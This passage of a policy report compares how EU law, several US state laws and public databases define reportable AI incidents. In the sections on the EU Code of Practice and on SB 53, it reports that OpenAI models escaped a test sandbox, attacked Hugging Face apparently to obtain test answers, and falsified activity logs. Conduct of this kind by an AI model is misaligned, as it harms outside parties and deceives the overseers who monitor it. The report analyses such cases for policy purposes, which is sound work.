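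**Breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights** are the only one of the four groups that the Act describes without the word "serious".

**Serious harm to property or the environment.** The Commission considers damage to property serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price, or €50 for a €1,000 laptop, but the amount is not decisive. Companies should also consider the scale of the harm, the property's cultural significance and its importance to people's livelihoods, so a single ruined laptop might still not qualify. The threshold is far below the $1 billion in SB 53. For environmental harm, the draft refers companies to existing EU laws, whose criteria include how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it can be reversed.

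### Two, ten or fifteen days

A provider must report a serious incident immediately, and at the latest 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption or for a *widespread infringement*, meaning a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Providers can meet any of these deadlines with an incomplete first report.

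A hiring system that discriminates in three countries could therefore have a shorter reporting deadline than an AI system that causes a death. A quick report can prevent more harm when a system is used in several countries, because it keeps harming people until someone stops it, so the shorter deadline does not mean that the EU considers discrimination worse than death.

A deployer, the Act's term for a company that uses an AI system, must tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not respond within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The deployer's duty to report matters for rights breaches because an employer may notice a pattern of rejections before the software's developer does. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents banks, asks in its *Consultation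 Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) why a deployer should get one day when a provider can have 15.

The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. AFME objects that responding to an incident usually requires software updates, and wants the rule to cover only changes that could significantly affect an investigation. The rule protects evidence, but a provider that has found a discriminatory model should be able to switch it off at once. *Regulating AI Agents* also criticizes the Act for not specifically requiring providers to report what their investigations find. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

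Fines back these duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found only three provisions that set both a reporting deadline and a penalty for failing to report, two of them from the EU.

### How large must a rights breach be?

Taken literally, Article 3(49) would make every breach of a rights-protecting law a serious incident if an AI system caused it. The Commission rejects this reading. Its draft says that companies should report only breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". It gives three examples:

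- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender;
- a credit-scoring system that excludes categories of people, such as those who live in certain neighbourhoods or have names from a certain region;
- a biometric identification system that frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds.

The Commission's reason is that, without a filter, companies would send authorities many reports that needed no action. The risk is real because an automated decision can breach data-protection or consumer law in many minor ways. Article 73 is also meant to give early warning of harmful patterns, which only become visible across more than one case.

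Because rights belong to individuals, a serious violation may affect only one person. Suppose that a facial-recognition system wrongly matches a man to a wanted suspect, and he spends a week in jail. This is a very significant interference with his right to liberty, but the current draft would not make a report compulsory because the harm is not on a large scale. If the same system had put him in hospital for a night, one case would have been enough. He could still complain to a regulator or go to court, but others might miss the warning that a report would have given them. The Commission could fix this by requiring either significant interference or large scale, instead of both.

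The legal basis for the Commission's reading is also weak. In its draft, the Commission argues that the phrase "intended to protect fundamental rights" should have a narrow meaning because Article 73 covers only serious incidents. This is close to circular, since Article 3(49) defines what a serious incident is. The phrase describes which laws count and does not mention the size of the breach. A court might conclude that legislators left out "serious" on purpose, particularly as the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident includes the word at the same point. However, the Commission aims to match the OECD's framework where possible, and its reading brings the EU definition closer to the OECD's.

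Industry groups mostly objected that the test was unclear. AFME notes that the draft requires a large scale in one place but elsewhere seems to include single incidents, such as one person being refused a loan. It wants objective criteria for a large scale, like the 5% minimum for property. BSA (2025), a software industry association, asked for proportionality in what qualifies as a serious incident, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the definition leaves terms undefined. These groups represent companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but they are right that the test is vague.

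*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) makes a similar criticism from outside industry. To use the rights category as a trigger, someone would have to map every relevant legal obligation, decide what breaches each one, and translate those breaches into signs developers can observe in their own data. The paper contrasts this with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's rules on digital failures in finance, which uses measurable thresholds such as more than 100,000 clients or 10% of users affected, or more than 24 hours of disruption.

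Numbers like these would help a company decide whether to report, but a headcount would work badly for discrimination. A lender could turn away every Roma applicant in a small country without affecting 100,000 people. The proportion of a group that a system wronged would be a better measure, although companies often lack data on their customers' ethnicity. The EU has started to address that problem by letting more companies process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

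### Where only the rights breach is reportable

Many high-risk systems already fall under other incident-reporting laws. For those systems, Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report only rights breaches, to avoid duplicate reports.

The Act states this rule explicitly for medical devices. If diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under medical-device law. If the software systematically performs worse for one ethnic group, the AI Act may also require a report.

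The draft guidance applies the same principle to critical infrastructure and to much of finance. One of its examples is software that manages electricity shortages and repeatedly cuts off low-income areas because it uses a proxy for household income. Another is an insurance tool that infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises people's premiums without their consent. Existing law might treat both systems as working properly, since the grid stayed up and nobody stole any data.

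This makes the rights category more important than its place on the list suggests. For a hospital scanner, a power grid or a bank's credit model, it may be the only part of Article 3(49) that leads to a report under the AI Act. This also weakens the infrastructure category, because providers of the AI systems most likely to cause a blackout already report blackouts under other laws.

AFME wants to extend the exemption to rights breaches covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It argues that companies would otherwise report the same event twice. That objection is fair if a system leaks customers' data, because the GDPR requires companies to notify authorities of security breaches that expose, alter or destroy personal data. But that duty doesn't apply when a lender discriminates using accurate data that nobody has leaked, so the company would not be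 reporting the same event twice.

### Elections and free expression

Political content is not a harm in itself under Article 3(49). An essay that insults a head of state would be reportable only if a high-risk system produced it and the essay led to one of the four groups of harm.

The EU rules address elections in several narrower ways. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is to influence how people vote, though it exempts tools that only help to organise a campaign. The Commission's draft also lists "the functioning of democratic institutions" among the collective interests that a widespread infringement can harm. Such an infringement can shorten the reporting deadline to two days, but only for an event that already qualifies as a serious incident. An AI failure that permanently destroyed an electoral roll might count as an infrastructure disruption, since the draft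 mentions the loss of civil registries.

Most AI-generated political falsehoods would not fit any of these. They fall mainly under the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Those risks include harm to elections, civic debate, public security and fundamental rights. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes these risk assessments and the related audits the starting point for examining AI built into such platforms.

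If a large social network's chatbot gave voters the wrong election date, the EU would look first at how well the network had managed that kind of risk. The network would not normally have to file an incident report. In China, it would have to report an unlawful answer under Article 14 of the Interim Measures.

The other major difference is that EU law protects freedom of expression as a right. Removing lawful criticism can therefore be a harm, and a government that restricts speech has to justify doing so. This applies even to the Digital Omnibus, which bans AI systems that create realistic sexual images of people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The law's preamble describes both bans as interferences with freedom of expression and explains why they are proportionate. For example, the first ban applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable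 people.

EU countries restrict some political speech. Several punish Holocaust denial, and EU law requires platforms to remove terrorist content. But these limits come from other laws, and a company that breaks one does not automatically have a serious incident to report.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Those with "systemic risk" face the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Wei and Heim report that, as of July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

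Article 55 requires the providers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must send reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The article does not set a number of days, and Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

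*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises most of the Code's deadlines, which closely follow those in Article 73. The Code's main addition is a category for cybersecurity breaches.

| Outcome | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
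| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if a widespread infringement | 15 days |

A report under the Code should identify the model, describe the harm and the chain of events, and analyze the root cause. It should also cover what the company has done and what it recommends the AI Office do. Companies must keep their records for five years. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm alliance act legal, says the Commission's template for these reports makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies somewhat more willing to report, although the AI Office, which receives the reports, also enforces the rules.

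The cybersecurity category was already relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that similar ones in future may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office, and the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

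The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. This part of the EU's system is therefore in operation, while most of the rules for high-risk systems are still to come.

### The law after the Digital Omnibus

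Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

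The timing of Article 73 is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online edition of the text, still gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Most plausibly, Article 73 is formally in force but will have little practical effect until December 2027.

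Even then, it will not cover every system. A system already on the market before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore use an unchanged hiring system from 2026 for years without the provider having to report discrimination under Article 73. Equality law would still apply, but the discrimination could still go unnoticed.

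The Omnibus also moves some reporting from national authorities to the AI Office. Providers will report there if they built a high-risk system on their own company's general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office must then promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. Exceptions to the move include regulated products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide.

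This should help the AI Office notice when one model causes similar problems in several countries. Rights bodies will have less direct access to the information. They can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay, and they keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

The AI Act will largely stop applying to machinery. By August 2028, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, including ones that reflect Article 73. An injury caused by an AI-controlled factory robot would then be reportable under that law.

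From December 2027, some organisations will also have to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk reports that the Commission is accepting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The assessments could make later incident reports more useful, because an employer that has written down which groups might suffer discrimination knows what to look for.

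The Commission does not appear to have published final guidance on Article 73 as of early December 2026. Its consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, it listed the guidance as still in preparation. The large-scale test for rights breaches therefore remains a proposal, which the Commission can still change before companies have to apply it.

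## The United States: death, injury and catastrophic loss count

The United States has no single legal definition of an AI incident. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Two federal agencies have reporting rules for vehicles and medical devices. Discrimination and psychological harm mostly fall under other laws, few of which require companies to report anything.

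### Harms that opponents can agree on

One good reason to build an incident list around deaths, injuries and large financial losses is that people outside the company can usually check them. Hospitals and coroners keep records, and insurers estimate property losses, so a company would struggle to hide a disaster. Nobody keeps comparable records of damage to social order.

Americans of different politics also agree that these losses are bad. New York's original frontier AI bill passed with support from both parties, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Discrimination is more divisive. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules on *disparate impact*, which cover practices that disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it. These are the rules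 a biased hiring filter is most likely to break, and many Democrats want to keep them. A frontier safety bill that took sides on disparate impact would have been harder to pass.

The First Amendment limits the list further. It protects criticism of the state, including much that is offensive or untrue. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that part of a California law probably violated the amendment. The law made large social media companies tell the attorney general how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how much content they had flagged and acted on in each category. A duty to report individual essays as "reactionary propaganda" would probably be even harder to defend.

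This argument explains why the Mao essay is not an incident in California, but not why discrimination is also left out. Rejecting a job applicant because of her sex is conduct, and US law has banned it since 1964. The constitutional status of chatbot output is also unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The government also has more freedom when it buys AI models than when it regulates them, so a federal order of July 2025 can require agencies to buy models that are free of ideological bias.

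### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *critical safety incident* as any of the following:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
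- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

One injured person is enough for the first and third categories, so the law's reputation for a high threshold is only partly deserved. The difficulty is deciding whether the injury had a qualifying cause, since the statute does not define "loss of control". If a hospital's AI agent ignored a doctor and gave one patient the wrong dose, the case could be reportable if the phrase covers any model that acts against instructions, but probably not if it means that nobody could stop the model.

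Under the first category, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

Deception is the only category that covers an AI hazard, and the general case for the US approach applies to it least well. Outsiders can count injuries, but usually only the developer can see that a model has hidden something from its monitors. The developer also has to judge whether the behaviour increased the risk of a catastrophe.

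### What makes a catastrophe

A *catastrophic risk* under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of this must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
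- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm that exceeds the numerical thresholds counts only if it also meets the second half of the definition. Suppose a frontier model recommended a dangerous drug combination and 60 patients died. The deaths would not count as a catastrophe because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. A $2 billion cyberattack in which criminals closely supervised the model at each step would not count either, unless the model also evaded control. The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates over many conversations, such as chatbot-induced psychosis.

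SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value of any size does not count as property loss, so iFlytek's 10% drop would be irrelevant in California. This exclusion is sensible, because any embarrassing news about a large AI company could cut its market value by $1 billion. But "property" includes intangible property, so the theft of valuable data could count towards the total.

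SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Every developer of such a model must report incidents, but only those with annual revenues above $500 million can be fined under the law for failing to do so.

### New York and Illinois

The incident definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) match California's almost word for word. Both include "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". They cover tampering with or theft of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". They also cover a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", with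 the same exception for tests. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are the same.

The main differences are in timing and enforcement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
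| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The Illinois fines and summary date come from the bill as the state's Senate passed it.

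Developers in New York and Illinois must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe it has occurred, even if they are still investigating. Most large developers will probably have to follow all three laws, so the 72-hour limit is likely to become the practical deadline in California too. Illinois also requires independent audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this requirement among the few features that distinguish the Illinois law from the other two.

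None of the three laws gives the public access to the reports. California's emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, without trade secrets or anything that could endanger public safety. It can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

### How bargaining narrowed the definition

California nearly adopted a broader definition. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, also by Senator Scott Wiener, which would have required developers to report within 72 hours any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Such events included the escape of a model's weights, a serious failure of its controls, and a model acting autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

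Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener based SB 53 on their work but kept making concessions to the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the late changes, which removed independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Anthropic supported the bill, while two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

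One change lowered the threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final text. A July 2025 version had set it at more than 100 deaths, according to the same committee's analysis of that version.

The enacted law still contains a second, wider definition in its section on whistleblowers. Under it, the theft of a model's weights counts if it leads to property damage, even if the model is not a frontier model. This wording may be left over from an earlier draft. It helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not add to what companies must report.

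New York's legislature also passed a bill that, like SB 1047, covered events that increased the risk of critical harm even if no harm had yet occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The compromise adopted much of California's text but kept the 72-hour deadline. The original bill set maximum fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

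Majorities in both legislatures had voted to count dangerous events in which nobody was hurt, so the injury requirement results partly from what the two governors would sign.

### A cyberattack below the threshold

The first major test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The company had been measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service their test environment could reach, and used it to get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Brandon Pho reports in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack and that agents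 falsified parts of their activity logs.

At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That is clearly right for three of the four categories. Nobody was hurt, and nobody has reported losses anywhere near $1 billion.

The deception category is less clear. KQED says SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. Agents that falsify their logs are arguably deceiving their developer to subvert its monitoring. The state would still have to show that they did so in a way that demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. Snow gave the official reading, but a court could reasonably read the statute differently.

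OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would add a harm that is easy to recognise and does not require injury. The addition would be narrow, because it would not cover a model that escaped and damaged only its own developer's systems.

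### Cars and medical devices

The older federal rules have much lower thresholds. Since 2021, a standing general order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. It applies if the automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under the 2025 version, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated driving systems, they must also file monthly reports of minor crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage, which is one-millionth of the amount in SB 53.

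The order does not require proof that the automated system caused the crash, so a robotaxi hit by another driver while waiting at a red light can appear in the reports. This leads to many reports about blameless cars, but it also prevents the manufacturer from deciding whether its own software was at fault. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer is the first to judge whether its model "materially" contributed.

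The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software that uses AI. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. US law therefore already covers some AI hazards that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act does not.

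If an approved AI scanner missed a tumour and the patient died, the manufacturer would probably have to tell the FDA. General chatbots are not usually medical devices, so if one told the same patient not to worry, its developer would have no duty to report to the FDA. SB 53 is aimed at disasters that mostly have not happened yet, and would cover the death only in unusual circumstances, such as loss of control. Whether a harm must be reported thus depends more on the kind of product than on how badly someone was hurt.

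### Rights and psychological harm

US civil rights law covers much of what the EU treats as a breach of fundamental rights. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work, and other federal laws ban it in housing and lending, whether or not the decision-maker uses AI. Victims can sue under these laws, while the EU's AI Act does not itself give them a right to sue. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him in more than 100 applications. In 2025, a federal judge let the age discrimination claims go ahead on behalf of other applicants too.

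But Mobley had to suspect the software first, as victims in the EU would, and few applicants see such a clear pattern. The decision to give disparate impact low priority also makes federal agencies less likely to look for the pattern themselves.

At least one US state has passed a law with a duty to report discrimination. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering algorithmic discrimination. Companies strongly resisted the duty, and legislators postponed the law before it could take effect in February 2026.

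Consumer protection law fills some of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and was more likely to do so in mostly Black and Asian areas. The case closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples of a serious incident, except that the FTC had to find out about it for itself.

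The most relevant rules on psychological harm cover *companion chatbots*, which simulate a friend or partner. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Users injured by a violation can sue. New York has required similar safeguards since November 2025.

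The annual figure may suit this kind of harm better than an incident report would. Gomez and colleagues argued that regulators should watch the rate of slow, cumulative harms. A yearly count of crisis referrals is a crude way to do that, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress, or only that the company has become better at noticing them.

### Are the reports too rare?

Critics of SB 53 say its threshold is so high that the state will learn very little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. At least until the first annual summary, nobody outside the state government can tell a year without incidents from one in which companies reported none.

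This is a serious problem for a law that is supposed to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way for policymakers to learn about AI risks before deciding how to regulate them. It says California will need to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. SB 53's definition does not yet ensure this, because it excluded the largest known case of AI models attacking another company.

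The law's defenders can answer, as the European Commission does, that a low threshold would bring in many reports that need no action. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office also gets information from large developers, which must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the state for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. That describes the law's light requirements fairly well, but its incident list is closer to the reverse, because it leaves out discrimination, which AI has demonstrably caused, and covers harms that remain hypothetical, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills 50.

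SB 53's duties are "cumulative with any other duties", so a company with no incident to report under it can still be liable for discrimination under civil rights law. This is a good reason not to read the statute's omission of discrimination as approval. But civil rights law rarely requires a company to disclose what its software has done, so the information is still missing. An emergency office that plans for earthquakes and fires also has little experience judging whether a credit model is fair. Without amending SB 53, the legislature could have the state's civil rights agency collect its own reports, with a threshold suited to discrimination.

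Newsom's spokesperson also says that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the annual recommendations it requires don't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Any change to the incident definition depends on legislators acting on their own initiative. In New York, by contrast, the new office's annual report must include any updates it recommends to the law as a whole.

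### Congress and the state laws

Congress has considered broader definitions but passed none of them. A 2024 House bill would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to study voluntary reporting of AI incidents. The Secure AI Act, a Senate bill from the same year, proposed a voluntary database of incidents, including events that raised the risk of physical or psychological harm. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill on testing advanced AI that defined adverse incidents to include loss of control and the erosion of civil liberties.

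Other federal politicians have tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order seeking to limit state laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, as IAPP notes. Wiener called the order "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

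The order cannot override a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. It also did not deter the states. Hochul signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

All three state measures let a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule instead, if the state finds that rule equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report, and the Illinois bill also requires equivalent independent audits.

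Congress might adopt SB 53's definition and then leave it unchanged for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a mistake, while updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree it needs changing. The group therefore wants any federal statute to let an agency decide which incidents companies must report.

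## Public databases: harms that people and the press report

In China, the EU and the US states, officials and legislators choose which harms companies must report, while other people choose which harms go into public databases. For example, anyone can send a news story to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether the story describes an incident. No law requires companies to report to these databases, and anyone can read the entries.

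### The case for outsiders

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) is a public collection that began in 2019. Its volunteers make the case for this approach in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). They argue that existing lists of harms mostly serve governments and AI professionals, that the public has had little say in identifying or classifying harms, and that companies have little reason to admit problems that could cost them money or drive away customers. In their view, a clear list in everyday language would help people complain and help journalists and campaigners spot the same harm in different countries. The group took no money from large technology companies, because such funding can lead researchers to play down risks.

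Governments also have a reason to leave out harms they cause themselves. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the scandal as one of the database's entries. A more recent entry concerns the alleged use of an AI targeting system in a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

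Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and about 25 volunteers wrote AIAAIC's list of harms. A fairly small group of editors, researchers and campaigners, rather than officials, therefore chooses what counts as an incident. They are unelected and not a cross-section of the public, but this matters less than it would for a government because their choices bind nobody and a critic can start another database.

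### From a news story to a record

Four collections cover AI incidents of all kinds.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody yet | Nobody |
| Who decides | Editors | An editorial team | Language models | The AI Incident Database's editors |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Public events that cause or could cause harm | Incidents and hazards, as the OECD defines them | Whatever the AI Incident Database includes |
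| Size | About 1,600 incidents (July 2026) | More than 1,500 incidents and issues (2024) | About 19,000 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | About 1,600 incidents |

At the AI Incident Database, an editor first checks whether a submitted story describes an event that is already on file. If so, the story becomes another source for the existing record. For a new event, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells the editor to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editor then writes a neutral summary of about 500 characters, using words like "reportedly" where the facts are in doubt. The database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", so a record shows that someone has publicly alleged a harm, not necessarily that it happened.

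The guide's list of harms includes injury, financial loss, and reputational, institutional and political harm. A wrong answer from a chatbot does not usually count if nobody relied on it. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It is near harm when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but usually not when a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

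AIAAIC's editors follow six steps: detect, assess, classify, summarise, approve and publish. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, say that the editors assess stories for relevance, impact, credibility and "volume", which presumably means the amount of coverage. They exclude some subjects, including geopolitics and artificial superintelligence. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so a harm that a company keeps secret does not count.

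The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those on the same event. A small language model discards AI stories that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The larger model classifies each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. An incident is therefore labelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe the harm as merely possible. Another model writes the summary and assigns the type and severity of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.

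The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a lawsuit filed six months after a crash could create a second entry. The AI Incident Database would normally add coverage of the lawsuit to the original record as another source.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model reads the database's sources and labels each incident by risk, cause and severity. The tracker's main advantage is that it applies one classification to the whole database, which human annotators have never done. However, it has the same gaps as the database, because it covers only the incidents selected for it.

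### Tangible and intangible harm

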